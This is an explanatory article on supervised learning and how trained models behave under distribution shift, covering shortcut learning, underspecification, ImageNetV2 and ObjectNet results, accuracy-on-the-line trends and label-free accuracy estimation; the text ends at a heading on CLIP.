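# Supervised learning on very large datasets, and how the resulting models behave outside their training data

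## What supervised training fixes and what it leaves open

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from examples that pair an input with the output it should give. Engineers use it to build programs that name the objects in photographs, turn speech into text, forecast the weather, play chess and control robot arms, and it makes up much of the training of the language models behind chatbots. The examples are finite and come from particular times and places, but the trained model is then used on inputs that were not among them. How it behaves on those inputs, and how far more examples or more varied ones help, depends on what the training procedure determines and what it leaves to chance.

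### Examples, weights and loss

Write x for an input and y for its label, the correct output attached to it. A training set holds n such pairs. The model is a mathematical function f that takes an input and returns an output, and its behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights, written θ. Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's output lies from the label, and training looks for weights that make the average loss over all the examples small:

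L(θ) = (1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

The choice of ℓ depends on the kind of label. When the label is a number, such as a temperature, ℓ is often the squared difference between the prediction and the label. When the label is a category, the model returns a probability for each possible answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. A model that puts 0.9 on the right answer has a loss of 0.11, and a model that puts 0.1 on it has a loss of 2.30. In gradient descent, the training program works out after each batch of examples whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it.

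The formula contains no reference to photographs, language or chess, which is why one recipe serves so many tasks.

| Task | Input x | Label y |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | A photograph | The name of the object |
| Speech recognition | A sound recording | The transcript |
| Weather forecasting | The state of the atmosphere now | The state some hours later |
| Chess | A position on the board | A strong player's move, or an evaluation |
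| Robot control | Camera images and a written command | The action a human operator took |
| Answering requests | A written request | A good written response |

Supervised training treats an instruction as part of the input. In "Translate into French: good morning", the whole text is x and the French phrase is y. If the training set contains many instructions, the model can reach low loss only if its output varies correctly with the instruction. Language models write a response one word or word fragment at a time, so a single written response supplies many training pairs, each with the next word as its label and everything before that word as its input. Most of the text used to train these models has no labels from human annotators, so the next word of the document serves as the label. Researchers often call this self-supervised learning, but the loss has the same form. Reinforcement learning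 instead scores the model's own attempts with a reward and needs no correct output to copy.

### Frozen weights and what the prompt can change

Developers normally don't change the model's weights θ after training. Its behaviour then depends only on those weights, its current input, including any instructions, and any random sampling among likely outputs. Two copies of the model that receive the same input and the same random numbers return the same output, regardless of what either copy processed earlier. A correction that a user types on Monday affects Tuesday's conversation only if software adds a record of it to Tuesday's input.

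The model's behaviour can still be complex. Its input can run to a million words. An agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps) also receives its own earlier output and the results of its actions as input, so it can change course halfway through a task with no change in its weights.

Chatbots that seem to remember their users work in the same way. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, a leading model's weights are frozen at release, and its "memory" is a separate database of notes that it can consult. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes deployed systems in general the same way, and treats long inputs as a simulation of memory. This was still the case in August 2026, when the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel observed in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that almost all methods for making AI systems behave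 as intended assume the deployed model has "a frozen set of weights".

There are exceptions, mostly in research. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys test-time training methods, which make small changes to a model's weights or internal state while it is in use, and systems that keep the weights fixed and write to an outside memory or a library of reusable skills. Only test-time training departs from input-driven behaviour as defined here, because a stored note or skill still reaches the model as input. Google's Titans design, described in Transformer, falls between the two groups. A small memory module updates its own weights in response to surprising input, while the main model's weights stay fixed.

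In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that freezing models after training is a serious limitation, because deployed models "learn essentially nothing". Human experts direct the learning from outside by collecting the data, choosing the losses and setting the order of training, and they have to build a new version if conditions change. In their view, a bigger training set cannot remove the problem, because no collection covers the long tail of rare cases and the world keeps changing after the collection ends. They accept that training on broad data and then fine-tuning on data closer to the application is a step in the right direction, but it needs much human work and carries no guarantee. They regard existing methods for adapting models during use as "minor variations over an overall rigid system". They want machines that can do what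 animals do, which is select what to learn from, switch between watching and acting, and sense how well they are doing.

A model whose weights are frozen can still adapt to what is in its prompt. Suppose a company gives a language model ten product names with the firm's own category codes, then an eleventh name without a code. The model may well supply the right code, although the coding scheme appeared nowhere in its training data. This effect is called in-context learning, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made it widely known. Its experiments gave the model an instruction alone, one worked example, or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and rose faster in larger models, without any weight updates. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*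 (2026) points out that, unlike retraining, in-context learning cannot overwrite old abilities with new information, because the weights do not change. However, the length of the input limits how much new information the model can use.

Whether in-context learning counts as learning depends partly on the definition. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues that it meets the mathematical definition, but finds in a large set of experiments that its reach is limited. Accuracy varied between formally similar tasks, and the models relied on regularities in the prompt, which made them sensitive to changes in the distribution of the examples. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) offers a theory that fits this pattern. It assumes that the original training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, and proves that a frozen model can then pick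 up one of those tasks from a modest number of examples. In this setting, the examples serve mainly to identify the task, since most of the skill is already in the weights.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can use patterns that are new to them. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, they defined novel meanings inside the prompt and then set tasks that depended on them. Openly available models often formed an internal representation of the new meanings but failed to use it, and the best commercial reasoning models of early 2026 did not use such patterns reliably either. Fine-tuning does not necessarily make a model use new information more flexibly. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models can draw wider conclusions from facts placed in the prompt than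 from the same facts added by fine-tuning.

Patel doubts that notes in a prompt can replace practice. He describes a line of students who have never held a saxophone, each of whom reads the notes left by earlier students, tries once and adds to the notes. He argues that no student will play well at the first attempt, however long the line. The analogy is persuasive for skills that are hard to describe. It is less persuasive where training has already supplied most of the skill, because the model is then more like an experienced player with an unfamiliar score. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer, expects further scaling of present systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. They disagree about how much of what a new situation requires is already in the weights. Nobody disputes that, when the weights are frozen, information about the situation has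 to come through the input, x.

### Why a held-out test is not enough

Before they release a model, engineers test it on examples they kept out of training. The usual method is to split the collected data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts then come from the same training distribution P, the range and relative frequency of situations behind the data. The test estimates the expected loss on new examples from that source:

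R(f) = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) from P

If a model correctly labels 9,500 of 10,000 held-out photographs drawn from the training distribution P, its accuracy on further photographs from P is almost certainly within half a percentage point of 95%. This estimate may not hold for other distributions. An input that never occurs under P affects neither the training loss nor the test score, whatever the model outputs for it.

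Different rules can fit the same training data equally well. Suppose a model tells cows from camels using two features. Shape, s, is +1 for a cow's outline and −1 for a camel's. Background, b, is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The model computes a score, w₁s + w₂b, and answers "cow" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative. The training set has 50 cows, all on grass, and 50 camels, all on sand. A rule that uses only shape (w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0) and one that uses only background (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2) both give every cow in the training set a score of +2 and every camel −2.

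| Picture | In the training data? | Shape rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 50 examples | +2, cow | +2, cow |
| Camel on sand | 50 examples | −2, camel | −2, camel |
| Cow on sand | None | +2, cow | −2, camel |
| Camel on grass | None | −2, camel | +2, cow |

The standard conversion from scores to probabilities turns a score of 2 into a probability of 0.88 for "cow", and both rules have a loss of 0.127 on every training picture. They also have the same loss on every held-out picture from the same source. If the animals are instead placed on grass or sand at random, the shape rule still gets every picture right, but the background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance, and its average loss rises to 1.127.

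In this model, the random starting weights determine which rule training produces. Shape and background have the same value in every training picture, so gradient descent gives w₁ and w₂ the same push at every step, and the difference between them stays at its starting value. That difference, w₁ − w₂, is the score for a cow on sand. If the starting weights are 0.3 and 0.1, the finished model gets every mismatched picture right, but if they are 0.1 and 0.3, it gets every one wrong. The two runs have identical losses throughout training, and they would still be identical with a million more pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand.

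A few exceptions would make the data favour the shape rule, but only by a small margin. If one picture in a hundred, in both training and test data, shows an animal on the "wrong" ground, the background rule scores 99% on the held-out test and has an average loss of 0.147, against 0.127 for the shape rule. Someone who looked only at the 99% would see little to worry about. The useful quantity here is coverage, meaning how much of the range of situations met in use appears in the training data, and the number of examples is a poor guide to it.

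### Underspecification and shortcuts

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its current name. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from P. The procedure cannot distinguish between these models, so it returns an arbitrary one, even when a model with the right structure is among them.

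The experiments in that paper are a real-world version of the two starting points above. The researchers used production-quality training procedures for images, medical scans, language and patient records. They trained each model several times, changing only details that should not matter, such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Scores on ordinary held-out data stayed level, but results on stress tests, which probe behaviour on specially chosen inputs, varied in every application. This variation is important because if the training data had simply been wrong for the job, the models should all have failed in the same way.

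A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in other conditions. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example of a network trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each predicted the label, the last because the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the drawings were moved. The examples did not indicate that shape was the intended rule. A network that processes every part of an image in the same way could not have learned this shortcut, so a network's design also affects which of the rules that fit the data it learns.

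Shortcuts in real data can be harder to spot. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others. Geirhos and colleagues also doubt that more data alone would fix the problem, because if cows mostly stand on grass, a thousand times as many photographs of them will still mostly show grass.

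Whether removing a shortcut lowers test accuracy depends on whether the shortcut provides information the model cannot get elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Those marks carried real information, some of it perhaps absent from the rest of the image, so the model with the best possible test score had to use them. Removing that shortcut lowers accuracy on the held-out test. In the cow example, the shortcut adds nothing that shape does not already provide, so a designer can remove it without lowering accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues believe redundant shortcuts like this are common, and suggest that steering training towards more trustworthy rules need not lower the ordinary test score.

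### Three ways in which conditions change

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the model is used. One way to classify these shifts is to factor the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x, y), as either P(x) × P(y given x) or P(y) × P(x given y). A shift can change one factor without changing the other.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. This happens when a speech recogniser trained on recordings from quiet rooms is used in a restaurant kitchen. Noisy recordings become common, but the correct transcript of any given recording does not change. A model that had learned the correct relation over the whole range of inputs would be unaffected, but training tests the relation only where examples exist.

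Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, while each label's typical inputs stay the same. For example, a test for a disease might catch 90% of cases and raise a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Where one patient in ten has the disease, half of all alarms are correct. In a population where one in a hundred has it, only about 8% of alarms are correct, although sick and healthy patients look the same as before. If the new frequency is known, simple arithmetic can correct the model's probabilities without retraining.

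Concept shift changes the relation between inputs and labels, so the same input now has a different correct label. "Who is the prime minister?" has one right answer before an election and may have another after it. No amount of data from before the election will help, and a model with frozen weights can give the new answer only if its input includes the news.

Here more data can even do harm. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, worked this out for ridge regression, a method that fits a straight-line relation and pulls its coefficients towards zero when data are scarce. A version with a single feature of variance 1 conveys the idea. Let the true slope be 1 in the training data and 0.4 in use. With no data the model predicts zero everywhere, and its mean squared error in use is 0.4² = 0.16. With unlimited data it learns the slope of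 1 perfectly, and its error is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. Had the slope in use been 0.7, the errors would have been 0.49 and 0.09, and data would have helped. The crossover lies at one half. For many features of equal variance, the condition for more data to help is

κ cos θ > 1/2

where κ is the length of the new list of coefficients divided by that of the old, and θ, in this formula only, is the angle between the two lists. The "no data" model is a weak rival, so the result does not show that large datasets are generally a bad idea. It shows that better knowledge of an outdated relation can be worth less than ignorance.

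The same effect appeared when the examples were given in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on about a million artificial regression tasks, each presented as a list of worked examples in the input. A longer list improved the answer when the relation in the final question differed only a little from the one in the examples, but made the answer worse when it differed a lot.

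Real shifts are rarely of one pure type, and their classification can depend on which features one considers. When the cows in the photos are on a beach, the relation between background and label breaks down, which looks like concept shift. But the relation between the whole picture and the label is intact, so if one considers the whole picture, only the inputs have changed. A model can also cause its own shift. A robot that reaches slightly too far changes what its camera shows next, and such errors can compound.

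### How far outside is outside?

Whether an input lies inside or outside the training distribution P is usually a matter of degree. A situation that makes up one in a million cases under P will appear about a thousand times in a billion examples but most likely not at all in ten thousand. Both datasets come from P, but the model can probably learn about the situation only from the larger one. Almost every new photograph differs from all earlier ones in its exact pixels, so novelty at that level means little. Novelty matters when the photograph differs in a respect that the model's rule depends on, and whether it does is usually unknown before testing.

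Whether a test falls outside the training data also depends on the level at which it is described. In the theory of Wies and colleagues, a prompt made of strung-together examples looks quite unlike ordinary training text, as they acknowledge, but the task it points to is in the training mixture, so the prompt is new only as text. A claim that a model has succeeded "outside its training data" is therefore incomplete without a description of how the test was new.

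For the largest models, even a complete claim is hard to check. Nobody can look through billions of documents or images, and an automatic search for exact copies will miss a paraphrase, a translation or a cropped photograph. Developers of commercial models usually don't disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot run even that search. Success on a supposedly new test may therefore reflect domain contamination, the presence in the training data of the kind of example that the test treats as unseen. Failure doesn't show that the test was new either, because the model may have had plenty of relevant examples and learned the wrong rule from them.

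Researchers partly get round this by making their own material. For the comparison of prompts with fine-tuning described earlier, the experimenters built new datasets whose facts were separate from anything in the models' original training, and controlled which of those facts each model received. Researchers can also change one thing about an input and see whether the output changes, which D'Amour and colleagues call contrastive evaluation. If a model's answer changes when the same cow is pasted onto sand instead of grass, the model depends on the background, and researchers can establish this without access to any of the training pictures.

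## Photo classifiers trained on ImageNet and tested on new photographs

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of image recognition in the 2010s. The most commonly used version has 1,000 classes, such as suspension bridges and Sealyham terriers, with about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 more for testing. Its makers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each class and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed it. Models are usually scored by top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test images for which the model's most probable answer matches the label.

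By 2019 researchers had been comparing models on the same 50,000 images for almost ten years, often adjusting their designs until the score went up. The models might have become fitted to those particular images, and might also have depended on details of the collection that a new set of photographs would not share.

### A second test set made by the original method

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images, now known as ImageNetV2. They took candidate photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period to the originals and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48, with instructions based on the original ones. At least ten workers judged each picture. The grids also contained pictures from the old test set, so the researchers could measure how often workers selected the old pictures and choose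 new ones with a similar spread of selection rates. They then checked the new set by hand and removed mislabelled images.

Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points.

| Model | Original test | ImageNetV2 | Drop | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
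| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

The ranking of the models barely changed on the new photographs. The best model's top-five accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. Top-five accuracy is the share of photographs for which the right answer is among the model's top five guesses.

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because a score on 10,000 images is accurate to within about one point. Overfitting to the old test images is also unlikely to explain them. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Overfitting should have made those gains shrink on the new test, because the newest models came after the most rounds of tuning and should have been affected most. Recht and colleagues concede that this does not rule out a kind of overfitting that affects every model's score by the same amount.

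The remaining possible explanation is the images themselves. The researchers built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, which differed from ImageNetV2 only in how often workers had selected the pictures.

| How the researchers chose the pictures | Average selection rate | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set (ImageNetV2) | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Each picture selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
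| The ten most selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs of the same classes from the same website, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them. This is about the same as the gap between the best and weakest convolutional networks (the dominant design of the time) published since AlexNet. The models were less accurate on pictures that fewer people had picked, but the researchers could not determine which visual features made those pictures harder. The old test set had an average selection rate of 71%, slightly below that of ImageNetV2, so the selection rate does not fully account for the drop in accuracy.

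ObjectNet is a larger, deliberate shift from ImageNet. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes it as a set of 50,000 photographs of objects at varied camera angles, in unusual poses and against diverse backgrounds. Of its 313 classes, 113 also occur in ImageNet. Unlike ImageNetV2, which reflects the habits of people who post photographs on Flickr, ObjectNet breaks the usual link between an object and its setting, so a model that relies on shortcuts such as the background should do badly.

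### Accuracy on the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. When they plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the original ImageNet test, the models trained only on ImageNet fell close to a line. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00, where 1 means that every point lies on the line) and nearly as good for ObjectNet (r² = 0.95). The line lay well below the diagonal, where accuracy on the two tests would be equal. People do about equally well on the original ImageNet test and on ImageNetV2, so the gap is not inherent in the task.

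The line is straightest when both axes are stretched near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them, and an ordinary scale draws the two steps at the same length. The probit scale corrects this with the bell curve of statistics. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The probit of an accuracy is the z for which Φ(z) equals that accuracy, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The line is then

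Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a slope of a = 0.946 and an intercept of b = −0.309 for 50 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2. A model with 80% accuracy on the ordinary test has a probit of 0.842. Multiplying by 0.946 and subtracting 0.309 gives 0.487, which corresponds to 68.7% accuracy on ImageNetV2. The same calculation gives 47.2% for a model with 60% on the ordinary test and 81.7% for one with 90%, so more accurate models lose fewer percentage points.

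Recht and colleagues suggest how such a line could arise. Suppose that every picture has a difficulty τ, every model has a skill s, and the model gets the picture right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy on that set is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

The probit of a model's accuracy is therefore a linear function of s on each test set, so the probit on one set is a linear function of the probit on the other. The intercept b is (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1), where 1 is the old set and 2 the new, and a negative b means the new pictures are harder on average. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. Its main assumption is that the same pictures are hard for all models, which would fail if some models had learned different rules from others.

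The pattern extends well beyond ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models on several tasks. On satellite images from later years, the models' accuracies fit a line with an R² of 0.984. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by copying the labels of the most similar training pictures, fell on the same lines as neural networks. Varying the training data from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, only moved the models along the line.

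The largest exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals in which the model must detect breast cancer that has spread. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. This looks like the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. The linear fit also depended on the kind of shift. It was poor for CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise added (R² = 0.44), but good when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures (R² = 0.93).

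### Effective robustness, and what moved models off the line

If every model lies on a line, a higher score under shift may only mean that the model is better in general. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness, ρ, as the accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

where β is the line fitted to standard models. Take a classifier that scores 80% on the ordinary test and 72% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 68.7%, so ρ is 3.3 points. A second classifier with 90% and 80% does better on both tests, but the line predicts 81.7% for it and its ρ is −1.7. (*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the term differently, for shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, which would give 0.90 and 0.89.)

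A technique with a positive ρ may still not be useful, because it may lower accuracy on both the original and shifted test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a technique is applied to a given model. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model, illustrates the difference. On a test that gives a model credit only if it classifies every frame in a set of near-identical video frames correctly, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on that test than ResNet-50 networks trained without adversarial training.

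Of the 204 models, 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training, training on distorted copies of the images, or a modified network. These techniques gave little or no effective robustness on new photographs such as those in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Effective robustness to artificial distortions, such as noise, blur and simulated weather, was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of 0.24).

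Larger and more varied training sets were the main exception, though the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had a ρ of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached 1.5. A network that used 300 million images from Google's internal JFT collection reached 1.1, but another trained on the same images had a ρ of −0.23, even though the collection was more than 200 times the size of the ImageNet training set. Extra data helped far more on some other shifts, with ρ as high as 29.1 points for paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, but the gains again varied between models.

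Taori and colleagues also trained models on subsets of ImageNet, some as small as one thirty-second of the training images. Accuracy fell on both tests, but effective robustness stayed the same. Cutting the number of classes did not change it either. Both experiments only shrank ImageNet, so they don't show what happens with larger datasets. The results fit the idea that more examples from the same source improve a model without changing what it relies on, while examples from elsewhere can cover kinds of images that the first source lacks. Similarly, Miller and colleagues found that models first trained on ImageNet left the line for wildlife photographs from new camera traps, but stayed on it for satellite images. They conjecture that ImageNet's many viewpoints help with new camera positions but are of little use for satellite images, which are all taken from directly above. CLIP, a later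 model trained on captioned pictures from the web, was much further off the ImageNet lines.

### Why the classical bound does not predict the line

Mathematicians had studied the effect of distribution shift long before these experiments. A well-known result by Shai Ben-David and co-workers limits how badly a model h can do on a new (target) distribution T, given its error on the original (source) distribution S:

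error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + D + λ

The first term on the right is the model's ordinary test error. D measures the distance between the two distributions using only the class of rules the learner can choose from. Any two rules in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and D is the largest difference between those fractions over all pairs of rules. λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in the class can achieve. If no rule works well on both, λ is large, and good performance on the source is little evidence of good performance on the target.

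To prove the bound, let g be the rule with the smallest joint error. Whenever h is wrong on a target input, either g is wrong too or h and g disagree, so error_T(h) is at most error_T(g) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most D. On the source, h and g can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so this rate is at most error_S(h) + error_S(g). The bound follows because g's errors on the source and target add up to λ.

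In the cows and camels example from the previous section, the shape rule and the background rule always agree on the training pictures. They disagree on half the pictures once the animals stand on grass or sand at random, so D is 0.5. The shape rule is right everywhere, so λ is 0. The bound therefore limits the error of both rules to 50%, but the background rule's true error is 50% and the shape rule's is zero. The bound doesn't reflect this difference because D and λ depend on the class of rules and the two distributions, not on which rule training selects.

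For photographs the bound is even looser. A large neural network can represent so many rules that some pair of them will probably agree on most old pictures and disagree on many new ones, which makes D large. A more basic problem, which Miller and colleagues point out, is that bounds of this type limit a model's distance from the diagonal, where both accuracies are equal, so they can give a precise prediction only if accuracy barely drops. Even if such a bound limited the change to 15 points in either direction, a model with 80% accuracy on the old pictures could score anywhere from 65% to 95% on the new ones. In the experiments, such models scored close to 69%. The bound is correct, but it allows for the worst case, and the models people actually train fall close to the line.

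### What averages can hide

Many researchers took the upward slopes of the lines as a sign that harmful shortcuts were rare in practice. Models that rely heavily on a shortcut should do well on the ordinary test and badly elsewhere, which would make the line slope downwards.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues challenged this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (October 2025). As an invented example, suppose one model has an ordinary accuracy of 80% and a second has 90%. On half of the shifted pictures, the first model scores 70% and the second 66%. On the other half, the first scores 60% and the second 80%. The second model's average accuracy under shift is higher, at 73% compared with 65%, although it is less accurate on half of the pictures.

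For each dataset, the researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which shifted examples each one got right. They then used an optimisation program to search for a subset of those examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. In chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. Subsets with a clearly negative correlation made up about a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs, nearly half of a set of online comments, and 6% of a set of hand-drawn sketches.

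A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the results need checking. Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models they had kept out of the search. The correlation in the X-ray subset was still negative, though weaker, when those models had entirely different designs. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples misclassified most often had a correlation near zero, so the subsets found by the search are not just collections of hard or mislabelled cases. It is less certain what the examples in these subsets have in common. One group of lung-lining conditions was more common in the X-ray subset than in the full set (68% against 61%), and the wildlife subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, but automatic descriptions of the photographic subsets gave inconsistent results.

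The study did not include ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, so it is unknown whether the linear trends on those datasets also reverse on some subsets. When the researchers tested models trained on images and text, without further training on these tasks, the correlations on the selected subsets were positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. They caution against interpreting this as robustness, because the models' training data may have included the public datasets, or the ordinary and shifted examples may be equally unlike that data.

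### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital or company that moves a model to new conditions usually has plenty of new inputs but no labels for them. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate accuracy without labels, using how often two models give the same answer for a picture. For pairs of neural networks, this agreement on shifted data plotted against agreement on ordinary data also forms a line. Where accuracy forms a line too, the two lines nearly coincide.

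To estimate a model's accuracy on new inputs, researchers measure how often each pair in a collection of networks agrees on ordinary and on new inputs, convert these rates to the probit scale, and fit a line. They then apply the line to the model's ordinary accuracy. On ImageNetV2 the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, this gives an estimate of 70.7%, two points above the 68.7% from the accuracy line. The method's average error on that test was also two points. A refined version, which uses each model's own agreement with the others, had an average error of 1.3 points on satellite images. Saved copies of one network from different stages of its training can replace the collection of separate networks, though the estimates are somewhat less precise.

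The refined method's average error rose to 5.5 points on Camelyon17, where accuracy does not follow a line, and to 5.0 on wildlife photographs. In both cases the agreement rates did not form a good line either, which gives the user some warning. With older methods such as random forests, agreement can form a line with a different slope from the accuracy line, so the estimate is wrong even though the plot looks good. The method also depends on networks making partly different mistakes. If every network had learned the background rule for cows and camels, they would all agree on every new picture and be wrong about half of them, and no comparison between models could detect this. Because the method estimates an average, it would also miss the hidden subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues found.

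### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Networks trained only on ImageNet still lose about as much accuracy on new photographs as they did in 2019. In *Fast and Useful* (October 2026), a ResNet-50 trained on 500 real photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes scored 77.1% on the ordinary test and 66.1% on the matching part of ImageNetV2. In the 2019 experiment, which used all 1,000 classes, a network with the same 77.1% on the ordinary test scored 65.3% on ImageNetV2. Turning an image generator into a classifier does not seem to help much. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) found no noticeable advantage for this approach on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

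Models trained on far larger collections lose less accuracy on new photographs. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and then on video, scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 80.2% on ImageNetV2 without training on ImageNet's labels. This drop of 5.2 points is half that of the best model in 2019. The line from Baek and colleagues predicts 75.4% on ImageNetV2, so the model's effective robustness is about 4.8 points.

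On ObjectNet, the same model reached 88.2% when it chose among the 113 classes shared with ImageNet but 79.0% on all 313 classes, so scores from different papers are often not comparable. Comparisons within one paper are safer. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for a family of image models of different sizes and measures their ImageNet accuracy on an earlier set of corrected labels.

| DINOv3 model | Weights | ImageNet, corrected labels | ObjectNet |
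|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 87.0% | 50.9% |
| Base | 86 million | 89.3% | 64.1% |
| Large | 300 million | 90.2% | 74.8% |
| Huge | 840 million | 90.3% | 78.6% |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rises by 3.3 points on ImageNet and by 27.7 points on ObjectNet. Strong models now score nearly the same on ImageNet. The large version of DINOv2, the previous generation, trails its successor by only half a point there but by ten points on ObjectNet.

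Label errors are one reason. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 50,000 ImageNet test images and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from several classes. With new labels that accept any of these objects, the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a specialised image classifier, stayed at 91.4%. Volkov and colleagues also estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNetV2 are wrong, and at least 436 of the 18,574 they examined in ObjectNet. The estimate assumes that models make genuine mistakes at the same rate on the old and new pictures. If the new pictures are simply harder, as Recht and colleagues concluded, the estimate will count some of the models' genuine mistakes as label errors.

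The leading general-purpose models of late 2026 still lose accuracy when other visual tests are shifted. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested them on 24 tasks, such as counting points and completing jigsaws, each in an ordinary and a shifted version. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 92.6% on the ordinary versions to 80.6% on the shifted ones, Gemini 4 Argon's from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 71.3% to 48.7%. None of the models had trained on the benchmark's examples for these tasks, so even the ordinary versions were not drawn from their training distribution. Part of the gap may exist only because the shifted questions are harder.

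## CLIP and the effect of web-scale image collections

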